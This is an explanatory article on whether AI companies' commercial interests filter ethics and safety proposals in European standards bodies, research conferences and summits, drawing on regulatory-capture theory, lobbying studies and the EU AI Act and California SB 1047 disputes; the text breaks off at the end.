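# Corporate profit incentives and the filtering of AI ethics and safety proposals at conferences and in standards bodies

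## How proposals enter standards, research conferences and summits

Companies that develop and sell artificial intelligence (AI) have employees on the committees that write technical standards. They also sponsor the conferences where researchers publish work on AI, and their executives attend the summits where governments make commitments about it. Proposals on ethics and safety come up in all these places. Some concern harms that already happen, such as bias against job applicants, and others concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. Many would cost the companies money, which raises the question of whether commercial interests decide which proposals succeed.

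Critics of corporate influence often say that companies suppress ethics and safety proposals. This is a claim about why proposals fail, so showing that companies took part is not enough to establish it. Filtering is a more neutral term for any process by which a body adopts some proposals and rejects, weakens, delays or never receives others. Every committee filters, since one that adopted everything would produce nothing usable. Capture is the stronger charge that a body meant to serve the public consistently serves the industry it deals with.

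"Industry conferences" here means research conferences with company sponsors, AI summits, and the plenary meetings of standards committees. Plenaries are included because companies pay for some of them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, reports in its investigation *Bias baked in* that Microsoft co-hosted one plenary of Europe's AI standards committee in Dublin in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. Researchers seem not to have studied whether trade fairs, where companies show products to buyers, filter ethics or safety proposals.

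Suppose someone proposes a rule that software for shortlisting job applicants must select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. If the software shortlists 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67, and the product fails. It would have to shortlist at least 24 of the women to pass. US federal agencies adopted this "four-fifths" ratio in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, but its use here as a binding limit in an AI standard is hypothetical. A numerical limit is useful to track because anyone can see when it disappears from a text. To comply, a vendor would have to measure outcomes by group, perhaps retrain the model, and at worst withdraw the product.

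### The route through a standards body

The EU's AI Act (2024) treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires its providers to check their data for bias and address it, but sets no numerical limit. Davis and Schmidt point out in *Standardised bias?* (2025) that the law lays down principles and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. That detail goes into harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to supplement an EU law. The harmonised standards for AI are written by JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. The 80% limit would belong in JTC 21's draft standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. The German standards body, DIN, lists a version dated November 2026 on its project page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

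Working groups of experts, who join through their national standards bodies, draft the standards. A company with an internal bias policy already has a first text to offer. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory. A firm spends little to follow a standard that matches what it already does, while an unfamiliar numerical test may require more engineering work. "Requirements cost industry a lot of money," an anonymous committee expert told the same investigators.

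The group's convenor then judges, with the group's agreement, whether it has reached consensus. In CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide for its members, consensus means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The guide distinguishes this from unanimity, which means no negative votes. So a vendor that keeps objecting to the 80% limit can delay it without outvoting anyone. In principle a consumer group can delay the limit's removal in the same way, but sustained opposition takes staff time, and large firms have more of it.

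The draft then goes to a public enquiry, which CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* describes as open to all interested parties. For the AI Act's standards, the Commission checks the draft before the enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. Anyone may comment, but only countries vote. Each country settles its position in a mirror committee, a national committee that gathers the views of interested parties. Four EU-funded bodies, known as the Annex III organisations, represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in this work but have no vote. The enquiry on JTC 21's quality management standard gave countries twelve weeks from 30 October 2025, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

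CEN's voting rules make the timing of an objection important. A country may favour the 80% limit, find it missing from the draft and like everything else. CEN instructs members to vote yes at enquiry only if they could accept the draft without their own technical comments. A member that has voted yes should reject the final text only if the draft has changed substantially or has failed its legal assessment. A country that votes yes while requesting the limit therefore loses most of its leverage to have it added. If a national mirror committee cannot agree, CEN expects the country to abstain, so a determined vendor can remove a supporting vote by blocking agreement, even if it fails to persuade the rest of the committee.

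A formal vote may follow. Nobody can modify the text at that stage, according to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*, so members can only accept or reject it. For standards the Commission has requested, CEN's *Voting policy* requires two counts, one of all members' votes and one of the votes of a subset, broadly the members from the EU and the European Economic Area. If the two results conflict, the subset's result decides.

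Publication alone gives the standard no special legal force. The European Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, so a product that follows the standard counts as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have to disprove compliance. The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to complete this route for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026, just under a year after the enquiry opened.

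Much of the hiring vendor's financial stake depends on whether the bias standard is cited. If the standard passes without a numerical threshold, software with a ratio of 0.67 could still be presumed compliant, provided its maker followed the prescribed procedures. An employer using the software would still be subject to equality law. If the threshold stays, the vendor must change the product or prove compliance another way, without the presumption.

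Companies do not control the last step, the European Commission's approval of standards. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) argues that the Commission has robust means of influencing both how standards bodies work and what they produce, though using them might damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reached a similar view of the Commission's powers. Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, and urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

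### The routes through a conference and a summit

The same proposal can also take the form of a research paper in which a team tests several hiring systems, reports their selection ratios and argues for a limit of 0.8. The team could submit it to FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where much of the research on AI bias and ethics appears. Before testing, the team needs money, computing power and access to the systems, and companies can supply all three. A firm gains when research improves its products, attracts recruits or helps its reputation. It has less reason to pay for a study that regulators or rejected applicants' lawyers could use as evidence.

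If an author works for a company, the paper may also have to pass the company's internal publication review before submission. The company weighs the scientific credit against the risk of revealing trade secrets or facing legal liability. Peer reviewers, some of them company researchers, then judge the work, and the conference accepts or rejects it. Sponsors ordinarily have no formal say in that decision, although the organisers may want their funding again the following year.

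A published paper isn't binding, but it can reach the standards committee. Davis and Schmidt quote the Commission's request for standards that reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A test method that researchers have published and debated could arguably count as part of that state of the art, unlike one that stayed in a company's files.

The host government sets a summit's agenda, and discrimination in hiring may get a session or lose its place to existential risk, investment or national security. Officials negotiate a declaration, mostly before the leaders arrive, and each government can decline to sign. In a text that dozens of governments must accept, the 80% figure would probably be reduced to a sentence about fairness at work, regardless of who lobbied. Companies brief governments, attend sessions and sometimes sign pledges of their own. They have less directly at stake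 than in a standards committee, because declarations seldom bind anyone. Still, an agenda built around investment can lead to contracts, a declaration that endorses limits gives legislators a basis for laws, and a voluntary pledge may be worthwhile for a company if it makes a law seem less urgent.

### Five forms of filtering

Refusal is the simplest form of filtering: the working group rejects the 80% clause, the reviewers turn down the paper, or the governments delete the line. Dilution weakens a proposal without removing it. "Shall not fall below 0.8" becomes "should not", which turns a requirement into a recommendation, or a duty to choose and justify a threshold replaces the number. Dilution is limited in the EU because documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption of conformity, as the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science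 service, explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). A vendor that wants the presumption therefore needs the text to contain some requirements, and benefits if they are easy to meet.

Proposals can also be filtered earlier, when the agenda is set. Whoever sets a committee's scope, a conference's call for papers or a summit's programme can leave out numerical limits, so nobody has to reject one later. The scope can also favour some proposals without excluding others. According to the abstract reproduced in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the European bias standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording gives weight to what the vendor set out to build, though it does not exclude limits set by others.

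Delaying a proposal keeps it from taking effect without rejecting it, and vendors avoid the cost of a limit until it applies. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology firms of deliberately slowing JTC 21. The JRC attributed the slow pace to the difficulty of reaching consensus on new work. Delay also hurts firms that want legal certainty, though a later legal deadline reduces that harm. After a 2026 amendment, the AI Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

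Self-censorship is the hardest form of filtering to see because it leaves no rejected draft. A researcher might drop a study because she expects her employer to block it, or an expert might never propose an 80% limit because he assumes the committee will laugh at it.

### What a claim of commercial filtering must establish

To show that commercial interests filtered out a proposal, a critic has to establish five links:

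1. Access: companies had a way to affect the decision.
2. Preference: they wanted a different outcome.
3. Action: they acted on that preference.
4. Change: the outcome changed.
5. Dependence: the outcome would have differed without them.

Suppose an early draft of the bias standard contains the 80% limit, but the published version only requires providers to choose a threshold and justify it. Vendors had experts in the working group, complained about the cost in internal emails, and asked for the limit to be deleted in written comments. This is better evidence than most investigators ever assemble, and it covers access, preference, action and change. It does not establish dependence, because the limit might have been dropped even without the vendors' objections.

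There are legitimate reasons to oppose a fixed threshold for bias, such as a minimum selection ratio of 0.8. The JRC, which does not sell hiring software, warned that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and recommended rules for choosing suitable ones instead. The same concern applies to bias. Davis and Schmidt stress that bias is a contested concept whose meaning shifts with context, so a standard can easily be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers. A fixed threshold is also hard to apply to small numbers of applicants. If six men and six women apply for a post and the software shortlists three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67 and the system fails, but shortlisting one more woman would raise the ratio to 1. An equality body might also oppose the threshold because it permits any gap smaller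 than a fifth.

The words "without them" are also ambiguous. A committee with no company experts would be free of commercial pressure, but it would also know much less about how hiring systems work, and it might drop the limit out of caution or adopt a bad one. A claim about *commercial* filtering requires comparing the real committee with one that has the same experts and knowledge but no financial stake in the answer. Nobody can convene that committee, so the nearest available evidence is indirect, such as whether participants with nothing to sell independently raised the same objections, and whether the text changed before or after the companies intervened.

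Self-censorship makes vendors' influence harder to detect. If nobody proposes a limit because everyone expects vendors to resist it, the vendors don't need to act, and an investigator who looks only for visible action will miss their influence. But if the investigator treats silence as proof of influence, the claim can't be disproved. Testimony from people who held a proposal back and can explain why is about the only evidence that avoids both problems.

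### How researchers look for it

Researchers have used six main methods, and each gives better evidence on some links than on others. Membership counts group a committee's participants by employer, which is evidence of access. JTC 21 publishes no list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. Researchers also use access-to-information laws to request minutes and correspondence, which may reveal preference and action. These requests fail when the public body doesn't hold the papers, as the European Commission said in 2025 when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes. Comparing successive drafts of a text shows what changed, but seldom who changed it. Interviews provide participants' accounts of closed meetings and are the best source on motive and self-censorship, but many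 interviewees speak anonymously and outsiders cannot easily check what they say. Funding records, including grants, sponsorship lists and authors' disclosures, show who paid for a conference or a paper. Citation analysis counts how often later works cite a paper, and can show whether company-funded research attracts more attention than other research.

Testing whether a proposal's outcome depends on company involvement requires a combination of methods. A researcher might find two committees that considered similar numerical limits but had different shares of company experts, compare their drafts, and interview the people who voted. Even then, the committees will usually differ in other ways, such as their legal mandate or the products they cover, and any of those differences could explain why one kept the limit and the other dropped it.

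## Two explanations for why costly proposals fail

When a proposal that would cost AI companies money fails, critics of the industry tend to blame capture. The opposing explanation is that the proposal was flawed or governments disliked it, and that companies at most helped others see its faults. People can fit either explanation to almost any failure, so choosing between them requires knowing how each one works and where their predictions differ.

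### Why a small group can beat a large one

The capture explanation is based on an argument the economist Mancur Olson published in 1965. If a group wins something all its members share, each member benefits whether or not they helped, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The problem gets worse as the group grows, because organising takes more work and each member's share of the gain shrinks. Small groups with a lot at stake therefore organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

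Suppose the 80% limit on hiring software would cost five vendors €10 million each and be worth €20 to each of five million job applicants. The applicants would gain €100 million, twice what the vendors would lose. Keeping an expert on the standards committee for a few years might cost €500,000. Any one vendor would pay that alone to avoid losing €10 million. The applicants could cover it with ten cents each, but somebody would first have to build an organisation to collect the money.

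In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the point that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers. Stigler added that a public vote on every issue would be far too expensive, so voters have to rely on representatives with wide discretion.

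Stigler's example was the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found that the limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so trucks competed less with railways), and where the roads were better. Together, the three factors accounted for about half the variation. His theory predicts the railway result. But one would also expect the road result if officials simply wanted to protect the highways, so even this example contains some ordinary public-interest regulation.

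Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. An admiring essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with overclaiming, and gives his line about regulation serving industry as the prime example. He also wrote mostly about industries that wanted regulation, such as the oil refiners who profited from import quotas. Critics of AI companies usually complain instead that firms keep rules weak or prevent them. Olson's logic also applies here, since a small group can organise to block a rule as readily as to obtain one.

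### The suspected mechanisms

Those with a motive to organise also need a way to change decisions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms they could use, sorted into five categories. The study was led from Trinity College Dublin and draws partly on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies.

| Category | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying; private meetings with regulators; political contributions; economic pressure on governments |
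| Conflicting involvement | Officials moving into companies, or the reverse; companies helping to write rules without a legal mandate; officials owning stakes in firms they oversee |
| Market influence | Setting standards in consortia that leave out other interested parties; setting them through market dominance; organising small firms to oppose a policy; economic pressure on competitors |
| Elusion (evasion) of law | Disregarding laws; misinterpreting them; relocating work; exploiting weak jurisdictions; retaliating against whistleblowers or authorities; bribery |
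| Epistemic and discourse influence | Sponsoring events; funding research and education; publicity campaigns; hype; complaints of unfair treatment; playing down harms; speculative studies; ethics washing (claiming to guard ethics without meaningful action); governments adopting industry's framing; presenting private interests as public ones |

To build the list, seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team compared their notes with earlier literature. The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that colleagues had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 89 of the articles and none in the other 11. The most common categories were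 epistemic and discourse influence, and elusion of law. In 49 articles, the team also found a justification for the companies' position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

These counts depend heavily on who chose the articles and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people coded each article separately, and at first they recorded identical mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and no mechanisms in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. The list also counts a government that repeats industry's view and dismisses the alternatives as an instance of capture. This assumes that industry influenced the government, which may have reached that view by itself. Birhane and colleagues state that their results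 do not address whether the mechanisms affected regulatory outcomes. The list is therefore useful for knowing where to look, but the totals are weak evidence of how often companies succeed.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with people who had watched the process. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and mainly concerned American policy on general-purpose AI (models that can serve many uses). Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics or researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation, four of those in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops such models.

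Interviewees looked at a table of possible mechanisms and said which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers regard as the problem, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, from formal lobbying to private dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviewees mentioned academic capture, in which industry money shapes what universities study, and nine mentioned information management, in which companies withhold some facts and publicise others. Only one raised procedural obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies.

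Wei and colleagues define capture more strictly than many critics do, as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not think American policy reflected capture at the time, although many worried about how much influence companies had. The sample was small and not random, but it leaned towards people outside the industry, which makes their reluctance to diagnose capture more telling.

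Lobbying budgets are easier to count. SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. Other published totals are larger because they include more organisations. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, gives €151 million a year for the whole technology industry, a rise of more than half in four years. That figure covers 733 registered groups, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) gives €73 million, counting only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. None of these totals separates AI from other digital policy.

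SOMO also describes one of the tactics behind the spending. While the EU was negotiating its Digital Markets Act, a law on dominant online platforms, a group called the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small firms. When journalists contacted the signatories, most did not remember signing. SOMO reports that a lobbying firm ran the group and that Google funded the group's work in the EU. The council replied that its website discloses the partnership with Google and that it helps small businesses engage with policymakers.

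### The explanation without capture

Companies have information that committees need. A vendor of hiring software, unlike most consumer groups, can say which data employers record, how much selection ratios vary by chance, and what it costs to retrain a model. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that most participants in European AI standards work come from industry, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Wei and colleagues, who study capture, also regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators expertise and a view of what companies are doing.

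Firms are also the main users of standards. An engineer who has to apply a clause will quickly notice if it doesn't specify what to measure, and a clause that nobody can apply doesn't protect anyone. Her complaint may be correct even if it also saves her employer money.

A single company also can't write the text alone. European committees work by consensus, so a vendor has to overcome sustained opposition from national bodies and from other firms, which often want something different. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that developers of general-purpose models might escape requirements that would then fall on the businesses deploying those models, and those businesses have good reason to object. Stigler noticed something similar in older industries, where the political process gave small firms more influence than their market share and gave powerful outsiders a say in the industry's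 affairs.

Company scientists have also produced much of the research that ethics and safety proposals rely on. In 2018 IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free software toolkit for detecting bias, and one of its measures is the ratio of selection rates that an 80% limit would use. A team based largely at Google proposed "model cards", short documents that report how well a model performs for different groups of people. Firms would be unlikely to give away tools for bias testing if they wanted to keep it off every agenda.

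Many proposals would fail even if no companies took part. Some are too vague. A clause requiring hiring software to be "fair" gives an assessor nothing specific to check. People who want regulation may also disagree about its purpose. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for it, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. Other proposals can't be tested. Even if everyone on a committee took existential risk seriously, it would be hard to write a standard requiring that a model pose none, because no agreed test could show that a model had met the requirement.

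A text can also address the wrong question for the body considering it. The Commission judged the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's purposes partly because it covers risks to organisations, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. That objection applies whether a company or a consumer group favours the text. Governments also have their own reasons to oppose a proposal, such as jobs, military uses or reluctance to let an international body bind them. AI companies aren't the only outsiders who lobby governments. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the established interests that AI may threaten and that might try to influence a regulator.

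Evidence from the United States weighs against one version of the capture explanation. The theory of information capture holds that companies gain an advantage by giving regulators more technical material than other participants can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work.

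Tran and colleagues conclude that comments *alone* give little support to the theory. The qualification matters because a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite sources in its comments. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which suggests that companies may leave some of this work to them. The result also challenges the argument that firms deserve their seats because of what they know, since one might then expect their submissions to contain more evidence. However, much of what they know is in internal files that nobody could cite.

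Tran and colleagues review earlier research on American rulemaking, in which the first studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence on final rules, but later studies with more data found that it did. A recent analysis of 854 federal rules found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which helps agencies build a record they can defend in court.

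### How each side answers the other

Critics accept that companies have expertise but question how they use it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested". One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. Listeners without the expertise can't easily tell the two apart.

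Companies also help create the lack of outside knowledge that makes committees depend on their experts. Another interviewee noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. If a committee drops a bias test because outsiders can't get the data to run it, the test is indeed impractical, but a commercial decision made it so. Defenders can reply that firms have legitimate reasons to withhold data, including privacy and security, and that the committee would know even less without company experts. The critics' point is a good argument for giving outsiders access to data, but a weaker one for removing the experts.

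Critics argue that requiring consensus stops a company from writing a standard alone but also favours whoever can afford to keep objecting. By Olson's reasoning, that is usually the vendors.

Critics answer that company research on fairness can narrow the subject of AI ethics. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, which draws attention away from inequality and the labour market. Defenders can fairly respond that standards can address measurable problems, while reducing inequality is a large aim for a technical committee.

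The two sides also disagree about what sincerity proves. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without their money and that it has criticised large technology companies. SOMO answered that each funded group may believe its own analysis, but companies choose to fund groups whose analysis will mostly support them. Both claims can be true, because money can give one sincere opinion more staff, reports and events than another without changing anyone's mind.

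The industry has also lost legislative fights. The EU passed the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act (a law on online platforms' responsibilities) and the AI Act despite years of lobbying. Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist, has argued against Olson that scattered groups such as patients, retirees and consumers often win representation, partly because policymakers find them more legitimate than firms. SOMO calls the first two of these EU laws a big step forward, but points to concessions that companies won in them. Legislators dropped a full ban on surveillance advertising, which tracks people online to personalise the adverts they see. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening and delaying parts of the AI Act. These concessions are real, but if critics treat every law as diluted and every refusal as evidence of capture, nobody can test their claim.

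### What each explanation predicts about one defeat

The dispute over general-purpose models in the AI Act is a concrete case on which the two explanations differ. The Act's first draft did not cover such models. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022 and became a success, negotiators tried to add strict binding rules for them. France, Germany and Italy turned against the idea and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. The stricter version failed, but SOMO overstates the outcome when it writes that the three countries' version prevailed in December 2023. The Act places legal duties on the providers of these models and uses a voluntary code to explain how to meet them.

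| | If companies caused the failure | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The text weakens where it would cost particular firms most, and new exemptions fit their products | The vague or untestable parts go, whichever firms they affect, and clearer wording of similar cost replaces them |
| Votes | Governments that companies lobbied hardest change sides, and similar governments that they left alone do not | Governments divide as they did on earlier technology laws, including those that companies left alone |
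| Timing | Positions change after companies intervene | The same objections appear in government papers before companies intervene |
| Afterwards | Companies oppose a clearer version too | A clearer version passes, even if it is expensive |

Some of what happened fits the first column. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet senior policymakers, and SOMO reports that the three governments changed their position after those visits. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the threshold of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Two other interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral, the French AI company he had helped to found.

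The explanation in the second column also has support. Negotiators were adding rules for a new technology to a law already well under way, and late, hurried additions often fail. France also had an obvious interest in a successful French AI company, with or without lobbying. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies lobby hardest when a decision is close, so governments will often change position after a meeting that didn't influence them. The most useful evidence would be internal papers from the three governments dated before the executives' visits. If officials were already making the same objections, the visits probably mattered less than SOMO believes.

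A single defeat can seldom show which explanation is right, since this proposal was both costly and hard to draft. Comparing many clauses would separate the two properties, because some clauses are precise and expensive, like an 80% limit, and others are vague and cheap, like an instruction to "consider fairness". If committees regularly drop the precise, expensive clauses and keep the vague, cheap ones, bad drafting can't be the reason. If they drop vague clauses whatever the cost and keep precise ones even when companies object, that is evidence against the capture explanation. A researcher would still need to know who objected, because expense doesn't always indicate a commercial motive. A hospital or a small charity may also be unable to afford a test.

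## Do leading companies back the safety rules that suit them?

AI companies don't oppose every costly proposal. Their executives have signed warnings about extinction, asked legislators for rules and founded organisations to write them. A third explanation for what happens to ethics and safety proposals is that companies promote the ones that burden rivals or don't affect their own current products, and resist the others. If so, a committee could adopt many safety rules and still serve commercial interests.

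Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, described a version of this in *The Intercept* in 2019. He distinguished between no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments without much effect on profits, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans a technology. He argued that technology companies could accept the first two but not the third, and promoted "ethical AI" to avoid it. On this account, a vendor of hiring software would support a duty to document its bias tests and oppose the 80% limit.

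### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in the magazine *Regulation* in 1983 how moral and commercial motives can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors one day a week. Politicians could defend the bans in public with the Baptists' arguments, and the two groups did not need to cooperate.

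Companies that back a rule often care more about its form than about whether it exists. In the 1970s, an American power station could cut its sulphur pollution by burning low-sulphur coal, much of it from western states, or by fitting equipment called scrubbers. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators in effect required scrubbers on new coal plants whatever coal they burned. The rule helped both environmental groups, which wanted cleaner air, and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, which wanted to keep their customers. Some plants could have cut pollution more cheaply by switching fuel.

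People often suspect that large AI developers want rules that small ones can't afford. Suppose a law makes every developer of general-purpose models pay for a $5 million outside safety audit each year. A large developer with sales of $10 billion spends 0.05% of them on the audit, while a small one with sales of $50 million spends 10%. If the small developer was making a profit of $4 million a year, it now loses $1 million a year and may close.

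Its customers then need another supplier. If the large developer keeps 30 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit, winning a third of those customers would bring it $16.7 million in sales and about $5 million in profit, enough to cover its own audit. Winning half of them would leave it $2.5 million a year better off than it would be without the law.

The result changes if the law exempts developers with sales below $500 million. The small firm then keeps its customers, and the large one simply loses $5 million a year. The large firm's support for the audit would be harder to explain as an attack on small rivals, but the firm might still expect the audit to reassure customers or prevent a more expensive law.

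The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected a small cartel of AI suppliers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had a commercial interest too. Academics worried about open research and investors worried about returns can form the same kind of coalition against a rule.

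### Does talk of extinction crowd out bias?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some researchers who study bias thought such warnings suited the companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, had already criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a massive scale and the concentration of power. An editorial in *Nature* that June argued that talk of an AI doomsday encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

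An 80% limit would apply to hiring software already on sale, whereas a rule about losing control of AI would, at least in 2023, have applied mainly to models nobody had built. A company could therefore support the second rule without changing anything it sold.

OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act fits this account. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Some of the company's proposed amendments later appeared in the European Parliament's text. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation.

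Some evidence suggests that the choice of risks also affects what companies have to test. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess their most advanced models for loss of control, but they do not always have to assess them for discrimination. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposed tests for cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, but did not mention bias. That could reflect a sensible division of labour, since a body that tests for biological weapons may be a poor judge of hiring software, but bias would then need a separate forum.

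Safety researchers reply that many of the people who warn about extinction have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Some of the industry's most successful executives also reject the warnings. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". If such predictions were reliably good for business, one would expect Huang to welcome them, since his company sells chips to AI companies. The predictions may help sales only until somebody proposes a slowdown, when they may start to threaten sales.

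Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against distraction among newspaper readers. It is weaker evidence about standards committees and summits, where time spent on one risk leaves less time for others.

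The safety researchers' other reply is that companies fight binding rules on catastrophic risk too. California has provided the best test of that.

### What companies did about California's bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had then crossed. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state could have sued over "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill addressed the risks that executives had warned about, and its cost threshold exempted most small firms.

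Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules and that a state law might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, and that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, but Congress had not created one. Several of the bill's opponents had pledged at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish their own safety plans.

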